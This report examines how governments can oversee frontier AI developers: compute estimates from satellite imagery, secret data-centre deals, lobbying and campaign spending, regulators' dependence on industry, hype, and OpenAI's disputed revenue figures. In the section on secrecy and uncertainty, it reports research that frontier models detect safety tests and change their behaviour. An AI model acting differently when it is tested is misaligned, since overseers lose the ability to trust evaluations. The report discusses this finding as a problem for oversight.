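Without figures from the developers, outsiders can estimate computing power by looking at the data centres. Epoch AI finds them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. In the images, it looks for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. It then estimates how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so this gives a good idea of how much power they draw. Epoch AI divides that power by what each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server, to estimate the number of chips.

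If the computers in a building draw 120 megawatts and each chip accounts for 1.2 kilowatts, the building holds about 100,000 chips, enough for Larch's training run.

Local permits provide a useful check. Data centres normally need permission for their diesel generators because of the air pollution, and the application may include blueprints and the owner's name. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

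Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its estimates of the power drawn by a site's computers are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100,000 chips, the true number might then be from about 71,000 to 140,000. Larch's training compute would be between 2.5 × 10^26 and 4.8 × 10^26, both above the American threshold. The uncertainty about how long Larch spent on training matters much more.

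Data centres missing from the data are a bigger problem than errors about known ones. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Many smaller sites go unnoticed, and a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

Chip sales data help fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating ownership starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers made up about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI then uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the customers, and checks the results against what each company spent on equipment. This works reasonably well for the total, but a mistake in one customer's share means a mistake in another's.

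A government should be able to do better than Epoch AI, since it can demand sales records, electricity bills and lease contracts. But it would need to train people to read satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse them, and that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells its model only to companies.

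Satellite images are least useful for finding out who rents a data centre. Epoch AI says that even when it has analysed a building perfectly, developers' arrangements for the site are "often secret". It therefore estimates developers' use of computing power mainly from financial filings, analysts' figures and what developers disclose about their power capacity. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI converts OpenAI's power figures into compute using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year.

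| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These ranges are wide enough that either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have been the largest user. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the widest ranges relative to their size, although their parent companies own huge numbers of chips. Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their compute between frontier AI and other uses. An outsider may therefore know who owns the chips but have little idea how much of their capacity the frontier developer gets.

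### The data centre in Beaver Dam

Even the name of the company behind a data centre can be secret. Wisconsin Watch, a non-profit newsroom, reconstructed how Meta came to build a $1 billion complex in Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people.

On 1 December 2023, the city's economic development corporation signed a nondisclosure agreement with Balloonist LLC, a shell company. The agreement mentioned neither Meta nor a data centre, and barred the corporation from revealing that the project existed. In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for a preliminary development agreement with Degas LLC, another shell company. That November it set up a special tax district to help finance the project. The agendas and minutes of both meetings did not mention the data centre.

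Residents learned of a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after the nondisclosure agreement. In April a news report identified Meta as the company probably behind it, and Meta confirmed this in December. By then the city had made most of the important decisions.

Officials elsewhere could have noticed a connection sooner if they had been free to share what they knew. In February 2024 Balloonist also signed a nondisclosure agreement with Menomonie, another Wisconsin city, which later considered a $1.6 billion data centre.

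Reporters have found similar arrangements elsewhere. In St. Charles, Missouri, officials signed nondisclosure agreements with a company called Spark Innovations. In an investigation carried by KCUR (2025), reporters used public records to link the company to Google. They found that at least seven companies involved in Google data centre projects, registered in four states, had one or both of the same two registered officers. Google didn't comment. Protests stopped the project.

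NBC News reviewed more than 30 data centre proposals in 14 states for *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025). In most of them, officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. Such agreements can also keep information from others in the same government. Wisconsin Watch describes a New Mexico county whose staff negotiated over a $165 billion data centre under an agreement that kept elected officials uninformed.

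Companies have understandable reasons for secrecy besides hiding their plans from rivals. A landowner who knows that Meta wants a site will ask for more money. Anonymity can also help a developer get larger subsidies or play one town off against another, according to Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026). These reasons justify secrecy while a company compares sites, but they are weaker once a council votes on public money.

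In response to public anger, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI promised during 2026 to stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments, though OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, points out that the promises don't always cover agreements signed by partners or contractors. One OpenAI project in Wisconsin still involves two confidentiality agreements between its partners and a state agency.

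This gap matters because frontier developers often rent their computing power. In Beaver Dam, reporters only had to identify Meta, which was building the data centre for itself. When a partner builds a data centre and a cloud company leases it, a town may learn both their names but not which developer uses the chips.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that lawmakers regulate the companies that build AI models instead of relying on the properties of individual models. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another amount, or count only spending on compute.

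They compare frontier AI with banking. Regulators can examine a drug before it goes on sale, and the manufacturer's later conduct won't usually make it more dangerous. But a bank can make a safe product risky overnight through bad management, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Similarly, an AI developer might leave a valuable algorithm poorly protected or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its systems. Neither problem depends on how much compute went into a model.

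A spending test would also make some of the arguments over training compute irrelevant. Larch couldn't avoid regulation by training a slightly smaller model and spending the money on other research. Instead of reporting each time it released a "new" model, it could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, including in models it used only internally. Officials would need accountants as well as engineers, but governments already employ many accountants.

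The sample law would also cover some companies that a revenue test misses. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could spend over $1 billion a year on research without coming near the $500 million revenue threshold that California and New York use.

One objection is that dangerous capabilities may become cheap to develop. If a small company could build a model that helped people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue that the biggest developers would still pose risks of their own and need special attention. This is a reasonable defence of their proposal as one part of a system, but governments would still have to watch some individual models.

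Spending can be as hard to define as training compute. If a cloud provider gave Larch discounted computing power in return for shares, Larch's recorded spending would fall but its capacity would not. Google would have to decide how much of its research budget counted as advanced AI. The sample definition also depends partly on whether a company aims to match or surpass typical human reasoning, which could cause disputes in borderline cases. These details would hardly matter for the largest developers, though, because they spend far more than $1 billion.

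A developer might also split itself into several companies, each spending just under the limit. If Larch divided $2.4 billion in research spending equally among three companies, each would spend $800 million and none would be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in areas such as banking and labour law, and that there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be obvious.

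Common control of the three companies would be obvious if they shared a name and a chief executive, but much less so if they had different investors, rented from different clouds and cooperated through private contracts. A regulator would have to show that the same people controlled all three before adding up their spending.

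## Do governments depend on AI companies for expertise and advice?

Officials who obtain a developer's contracts, share register and compute records may still need the developer's help to understand them. But even the developer's engineers don't have answers to some questions about AI models.

### Secrecy and uncertainty

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, examines six ways of overseeing AI, from American rules on sentencing software to developers' own safety policies. He describes six kinds of obstacle to understanding and says that disclosure would completely remove only one.

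| Obstacle | Rost's example | Would disclosure remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company keeps information secret | Software that helps judges with sentencing | Yes |
| Officials have too much to review | Over 1,250 AI medical devices authorised in the US | Partly |
| Technical bodies turn broad legal principles into detailed standards | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Nobody has a reliable way to measure the thing | AI abilities, which inspectors can't count like nuclear centrifuges | No |
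| A model notices a test and changes its behaviour | Safety tests by Britain's AI Security Institute | No |
| A company writes the rules, runs the checks and interprets the results | Developers' voluntary safety commitments | No |

Some American courts use a program called COMPAS in sentencing to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret, so Wisconsin's supreme court couldn't check it and told judges to use the scores with caution. But the program is a fairly simple statistical model that predicts reoffending about as accurately as untrained volunteers do. Anyone with statistical training could assess it if the company disclosed the method.

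Disclosure wouldn't help in the same way with a model that can recognise a safety test. Rost cites evidence that frontier models detect tests with close to 80% accuracy and adjust their answers. Tests can therefore reveal a dangerous ability without being able to rule one out. If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon in every test, it may be safe, or it may have noticed the tests. Even if the developer gave officials the model's weights and all its training records, they might be unable to tell which, and the developer's own engineers would have the same problem.

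Even the people who build frontier models can only partly understand them, as Tran (2026) also argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box*. Tran gives the example of image-recognition software that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Methods for explaining a model's answers can contradict one another, and a convincing explanation may not describe what the model did.

Rost did all the ratings himself and had only six cases. He acknowledges that he can't tell whether oversight is weakest for the most capable models because they are hard to understand or because the rules for them are weak.

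Governments struggle to find out who holds power over a developer mainly because the information is secret. For example, somebody at Anthropic knows the revenue targets that affect Google's funding, and somebody at OpenAI knows whether Sam Altman has ever overruled his safety advisers. Technical uncertainty matters mainly for the authority to release a model. An official might learn who approved a release but still have to rely on the company's interpretation of its own tests to judge whether the approval was reasonable.

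Officials can sometimes regulate a technology without fully understanding it. Tran points out that regulators have approved drugs without fully knowing how they work, relying on trials, staged approval and later monitoring. Rost adds that a regulator can order a company to shut down a system without understanding its internal structure. The regulator needs the legal power to give that order.

### Four public bodies compared

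The EU and New York have given their AI offices legal powers over developers, while Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rely on developers' cooperation.

| Body | People and money | Can it demand information? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 staff in 2026, with over 40 in the safety unit; €46.5 million to start | Yes, and it can fine companies |
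| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 staff in 2025, about 90 of them technical; £100 million to start | No |
| US CAISI | Part of a federal standards agency; $10 million to start | No |
| New York's office | New; part of the state's financial regulator | Yes, from large frontier developers |

The EU AI Office has had the strongest powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require access to them and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The European Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation (ABC News, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

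The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models that pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

A few weeks earlier, the office had been much less well informed. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news article (高, 2026), reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. The office now has more power to ask about such an incident, but someone still has to know that it happened.

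The European Commission's AI Office also has few people for the job. Stan said the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the safety unit had over 40, most with technical backgrounds. The office as a whole is smaller than planned. Virkkunen wrote in *Answer for question E-001868/25* (2025) that the office aimed to have the equivalent of 202 full-time staff by the end of that year. In July 2026 the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies.

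Pay is one reason for the shortage. Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found jobs advertised at between $55,000 and $120,000, taxed lightly. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn over $1 million. Applicants to the office must also be EU citizens, and some took other jobs while waiting months for an answer.

Britain has found hiring easier. Its institute can employ people of nearly any nationality and pay more than the usual civil service rates. In 2025 it advertised senior research posts at up to about £145,000, and at least two EU office staff moved there that year. The institute's senior recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind.

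No British law lets the AI Security Institute require developers to give it access to their models. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers created it without legislation. Rost notes that it can't make a developer change a model or delay a release. If a developer refuses to let it test a model, nobody has to tell Parliament.

CAISI is in a similar position. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and has little power over companies. Its predecessor signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Federal salary scales generally stop at a little under $200,000, so CAISI can pay more than the EU office but much less than the companies whose models it tests.

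New York's new office will receive developers' ownership statements and safety reports, and the state's attorney general has set up an AI unit to enforce the law. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. That experience should help with ownership and contracts, though probably less with judging a safety test.

### What lobbying registers show

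The US federal lobbying register shows roughly how fast AI companies have increased their lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much. These figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report based on a Financial Times article. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years.

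Lobbying spending by AI companies rose again over the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published by the news division of the watchdog group POGO. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

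These sums are tiny for such companies. The amount Anthropic spent on six months of lobbying would have covered about 45 minutes of its computing and infrastructure costs last summer. Small sums can still buy a lot of access, because a few lobbyists who know the right officials may be enough.

The American lobbying register also leaves out a lot. A company reports its total lobbying spending and lists the bills and agencies it lobbied on, but it doesn't have to give the amount spent on each bill or say what it asked for. The federal figures exclude advertising, grants to researchers and lobbying of state governments. Staff who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for the company generally don't have to register as lobbyists.

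The EU and Britain collect different information about lobbying, which makes comparison difficult. In October 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated from the EU's register that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions. That figure covers hundreds of companies and trade groups, and many subjects besides AI. Britain's register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, and it doesn't record how much they spend. A lobbyist on OpenAI's own staff wouldn't be on it, although government departments separately publish lists of ministers' meetings.

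### Campaign money

AI companies and their backers have spent far more on elections. OpenAI, Anthropic and a small group of executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of this went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but they can take money from "dark money" groups that don't name theirs. Official records can therefore show which group paid for an advertisement without showing who originally provided the money.

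*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. A state legislator considering such a rule would have had good reason to take this threat into account, even if none of the money had yet gone to an opponent.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The $180 million includes money from donors on both sides, so it measures the industry's interest in AI policy better than its opposition to regulation.

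### Jobs, advisory seats and standards

People who move between AI companies and governments take knowledge and loyalties with them. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before joining the UK's AI Security Institute and advising the prime minister on AI. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that she would also be security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister in 2023, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025.

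Leung's experience is probably very useful to a government that has to understand how developers work. Someone hired from a developer may also know which questions its managers would rather avoid. The more obvious danger is that officials who expect to work for a developer later may not want to offend it. Neither Leung's career nor Sunak's is evidence that a company received a favour.

Advisory bodies give companies a more formal voice. The EU's AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum, which the European Commission describes as a balanced selection of members from industry, universities, think tanks and civil society. Applications closed in September 2025. In April 2026, campaign groups complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that the forum was taking too long to set up and that they knew little about the process. Companies with their own lobbyists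 can still reach officials while they wait for such a forum, but small charities may have few other ways to do so.

Technical standards get less public attention than lobbying, but they can determine what a law means in practice. The AI Act, for instance, requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems but leaves much of the detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. Once the Commission has accepted their standards, a company that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. If a standard defined human oversight as having one employee who could press a stop button, a company might comply even if that employee had no time to look at what the system was doing.

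Companies can afford to send engineers to standards meetings for years. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory found that just over half the members of the main European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Their technical knowledge helps make the standards workable. But Rost argues that the process replaces a political debate about fairness with engineering judgement, and that voters never approved the result.

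### Has the industry captured AI policy?

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and two colleagues tried to find out how the industry influences American policy when most of the relevant conversations are private. They interviewed AI policy experts in 17 anonymous sessions that January and February. The experts, mostly in the United States, included current and former congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. Wei showed each of them a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

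| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The numbers show how many interviews each method came up in, but not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was small, and the table may have prompted some answers. Campaign donations weren't among the six most common answers, but that ranking may be out of date given how much the industry spent in 2026.

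Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as occurring when industry influence results in a policy that goes against the public interest. By this definition, a company hasn't captured officials if it persuades them to adopt a good safety rule, or if it lobbies for a bad rule and fails. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. They worried mainly that the industry would get weak rules or none, whereas much of the older research on capture concerns large companies that use strict rules to keep out competitors.

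In the more recent *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of methods that can lead to regulatory capture. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing laws. Companies and officials often defended such conduct by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. The University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, adds that some public officials owned shares in companies subject to regulation.

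Birhane and colleagues consider the situation an emergency. Their count is good evidence that the industry uses many kinds of influence, but it can't show how many policies changed as a result. A single private meeting that stopped a bill could matter more than 200 newspaper articles that had no effect.

### A change that OpenAI asked for

The EU's AI Act shows how hard it is to prove influence even when a company got what it wanted. The Act imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2022, some drafts suggested treating general-purpose AI as high-risk too. OpenAI sent European officials a white paper arguing for a narrower approach and saying that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) gives this as an example of regulatory capture.

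Neither the version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 nor the final Act treats general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. This does not show that OpenAI's white paper caused the change.

But companies other than OpenAI also had concerns. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the Act to slow innovation in the EU, and 16% were considering stopping their AI work or moving it abroad. Some lawmakers also had a principled reason to drop the wording, because under the Commission's original proposal a system's risk depended mainly on how people would use it. The public record would look much the same if these lawmakers had decided to drop the wording before they read the white paper.

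OpenAI didn't get everything a developer might want, either. The final Act created separate duties for general-purpose models, including risk assessments and incident reports for the most powerful ones. One expert told Wei that the industry had tried to raise the compute threshold for these extra duties. Lawmakers set it at a tenth of the level California and New York later chose.

To show that OpenAI changed the law, a researcher would need evidence such as an email in which a negotiator said the white paper had changed their mind. Researchers could also underestimate companies' influence. Companies may have the most influence when they persuade officials never to propose a rule, which leaves no earlier draft containing the rule to compare with the final one.

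### Customer, promoter and regulator

Governments also want things from AI companies that have little to do with regulation. In October 2026, the British government announced a £100 million laboratory to detect biological threats with AI. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The companies could therefore contribute twice as much as the taxpayer, though that figure depends on prices they set themselves.

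The same announcement included another £120 million for the AI Security Institute to continue testing AI systems, and an extra £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. The laboratory is separate from the institute, and nobody has shown that the credits affected a safety test. But ministers who need a company's help with one project may be reluctant to criticise it over another.

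CAISI may also find it awkward, given its duties, to publish a finding that would support stricter rules abroad. When the Trump administration gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, the Commerce Department described it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. Commerce also wanted CAISI to guard against foreign rules that the department considered unnecessary burdens on American technology.

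The conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much pressure a government can apply as a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

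On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure intended mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

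The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's managers, and many people would not want a supplier to decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. The argument for Anthropic is that a company can choose what it sells and that the government could have bought from someone else. Punishing a supplier for its safety limits goes well beyond ending a contract.

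The government could easily identify who held power in this case, because the restrictions were in the terms on which it used Claude. It also acted very quickly, which supports the view that governments can use their power over AI companies when they want to. But it still depended somewhat on Anthropic. Trump gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to stop using Claude, presumably because they couldn't replace it immediately.

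Other developers will have noticed what happened. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model might hesitate to tell CAISI if it fears losing a military contract as a result. It might also relax a safety limit to keep a government department as a large customer, and that department would then be undermining the caution that another part of the same government was trying to encourage.

### Cooperation or independence?

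One argument for working closely with developers is that they employ many of the leading experts and control access to their unreleased models. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry involvement is desirable because it gives regulators technical knowledge. Cooperation can also start sooner than regulation. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and couldn't enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, while Britain's institute was testing models within months of its creation, without waiting for a law. Engineers may also speak more freely in a joint research project than when answering a formal demand, because lawyers will probably check those answers first.

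A government that relies on a developer for expertise can lose the developer's cooperation when officials need it most. The developer is also likely to be most helpful on subjects where openness does little harm to its interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that the dominant technology companies that supply expertise to policymakers "are not disinterested". Even evaluators who work inside a developer are usually there at its invitation.

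Governments could employ their own independent experts for little money by the industry's standards. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, eight think tanks want the EU to have 160 enforcement staff by 2030. If each earned $120,000, the top salary in the EU office's 2025 advertisements, they would cost $19.2 million a year. Meta would spend that much on federal lobbying in about ten months at its latest rate. The EU would probably have to pay more to attract the best people, but even double the salaries would be small compared with the fines it can impose. Whether the EU has enough staff therefore depends at least partly on political will.

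One objection to strengthening regulators is that it gives companies more reason to try to capture them. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers may expose the public to this danger if they rush to protect it from AI. But a weak regulator is no safer if it relies on the industry for advice on what its rules should mean. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in both government and civil society, with independent funding and stricter ethics rules, so that officials can get advice from outside the industry.

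How much help officials need from AI companies depends on what they are trying to find out. To learn whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, they may have to work with the people who built it, since nobody yet has a complete answer. They need much less help to learn who can dismiss a chief executive or withhold $10 billion, because the company already knows and a lawyer entitled to see the contract could usually find out.

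## Does hype make AI companies harder to oversee?

Much of what officials hear about AI comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. Hype here means claims that go beyond their evidence. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) applies a strict version of this definition, under which a claim about an AI system is hype unless reproducible research or rigorous theory supports it. The research must also hold up outside the original experiment.

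By this definition, a claim can be hype and still come true. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, claimed, without any tests to support it, that its next model would do a week's engineering work unaided, the claim would be hype even if the model later did so.

Five kinds of claim matter most for oversight, and each needs a different check.

| Subject | Example | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
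| Capability | Software can read people's emotions | Independent tests |
| Revenue | OpenAI takes in $70 billion a year | Audited accounts |
| Planned investment | Partners will spend $500 billion on data centres | Signed loans and finished buildings |
| Danger | AI could cause human extinction | Tests for some steps, argument for the rest |
| International competition | A new rule would let China win | Comparisons of models and chips, and evidence of what the rule would cost |

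Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the term "deep hype" for claims that have no date by which anyone could check them. Hype about an ordinary product tends to fade once people can try it, but artificial general intelligence has no agreed definition and no fixed arrival date, so it is very hard to show that a promise about it has failed. In September 2024, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean six years or more than twenty.

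### How hype could weaken oversight

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hype about artificial general intelligence displaces democratic oversight. The paper is theoretical. It draws on what AI leaders have said and written, and doesn't measure how lawmakers responded. Other evidence supports some parts of the argument better than others.

Hype could make lawmakers hurry. When a company says that a huge opportunity will go to whoever moves first, often adding that China is close behind, lawmakers may come to see delay as the main danger and think that a rule that might slow the company down would do more harm than good.

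Hype may have made AI companies harder to oversee in California. In 2024 the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that he was concerned about hindering innovation in a competitive global industry. He signed a different law, SB 53, a year later. The competition was real, since Chinese models were among the world's best by March 2026, but it is much less clear that the vetoed bill would have affected who won.

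Hype could draw attention away from who owns AI companies. A hearing lasts a few hours, and senators who spend that time discussing whether AI will eliminate poverty or cause human extinction have less time to ask who appoints a developer's directors.

The best-known hearing on AI only partly supports the idea that hype makes AI companies harder to oversee. On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned a US Senate committee about the dangers of advanced AI, while Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, said that artificial general intelligence was not that close "despite all of the media hype". But senators also brought up money and ownership. John Kennedy asked whether Altman made a lot of money, and Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI. Cory Booker pointed out that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic. Altman's lack of equity was not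 a good measure of his power, because a chief executive can approve a release without owning shares.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

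Headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In one experiment, people who read them also rated the impact of present harms, such as bias and job losses, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger follow-up did not replicate this result.

The experiments tested how members of the public rate risks, not how legislators decide what to investigate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that warnings could still affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The experiments also measured concern about AI's effects rather than about who owns AI companies.

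American rules offer some evidence against the distraction theory. Fears of catastrophe did much to motivate both President Biden's 2023 executive order and New York's RAISE Act. Yet the order made companies report their large computing clusters, and the RAISE Act makes private developers name their larger owners. In these cases, fear of catastrophe gave officials a reason to ask who controlled AI.

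Hype may also discourage lawmakers from asking whether a product works, because they risk looking ignorant if everyone else seems to accept that it does. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a study of AI products that promise things it considers impossible, found that several American policy documents omitted this question. A presidential advisory committee examined the data and biases of crime-prediction software but did not ask whether its predictions were valid. Federal guidance on hiring software likewise covered bias but not whether the software could identify good employees.

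The documents show that officials left out the question of who controls a developer, but not why. They may have believed the hype, or they may have been specialists in discrimination who wrote about what they knew. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that officials' respect for the industry gave it influence. But the claim that hype stops lawmakers from asking this question is supported only by argument.

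### The disputed $20 billion

On 29 September 2026, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), Mills put it at $50 billion.

Annualised revenue is a projection. A company that takes in $4 billion in a month might multiply that by 12 and report $48 billion, although it may never earn that much in a year. OpenAI combines its subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

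Mills reported that the two figures for OpenAI differed mainly because of sales through partners. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. For some of its partner sales, OpenAI would record only the $80 it receives. Both companies are left with $80, and both methods comply with American accounting rules. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

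How an AI company reports revenue from sales through a cloud company depends partly on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product, as the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Anthropic treats itself as the seller and the cloud company as its agent. A revenue figure can therefore depend on a judgement about who has power over customers, and McKenna says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

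It is still unclear who produced the $70 billion figure. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) collects the conflicting accounts. The Financial Times attributed the figure to investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the figure to investors, but a source told CNN that it hadn't come from OpenAI. According to The Information, it came from one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said annualised revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

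The Information's account suggests another way the figure could have gone wrong. News reports had put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August, but that included revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. An investor who applied Friar's 70% growth rate to $41 billion would have got roughly $70 billion, while a starting figure of $29 billion would have given roughly $50 billion.

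Partner sales would have to add 40% to revenue to explain the whole gap between $50 billion and $70 billion. Yet a source told Axios that Anthropic's revenue would fall by only 6% to 10% if it counted only its own share of partner sales. OpenAI's partners may account for more of its sales, so 40% isn't impossible, but an official would need the contracts to check.

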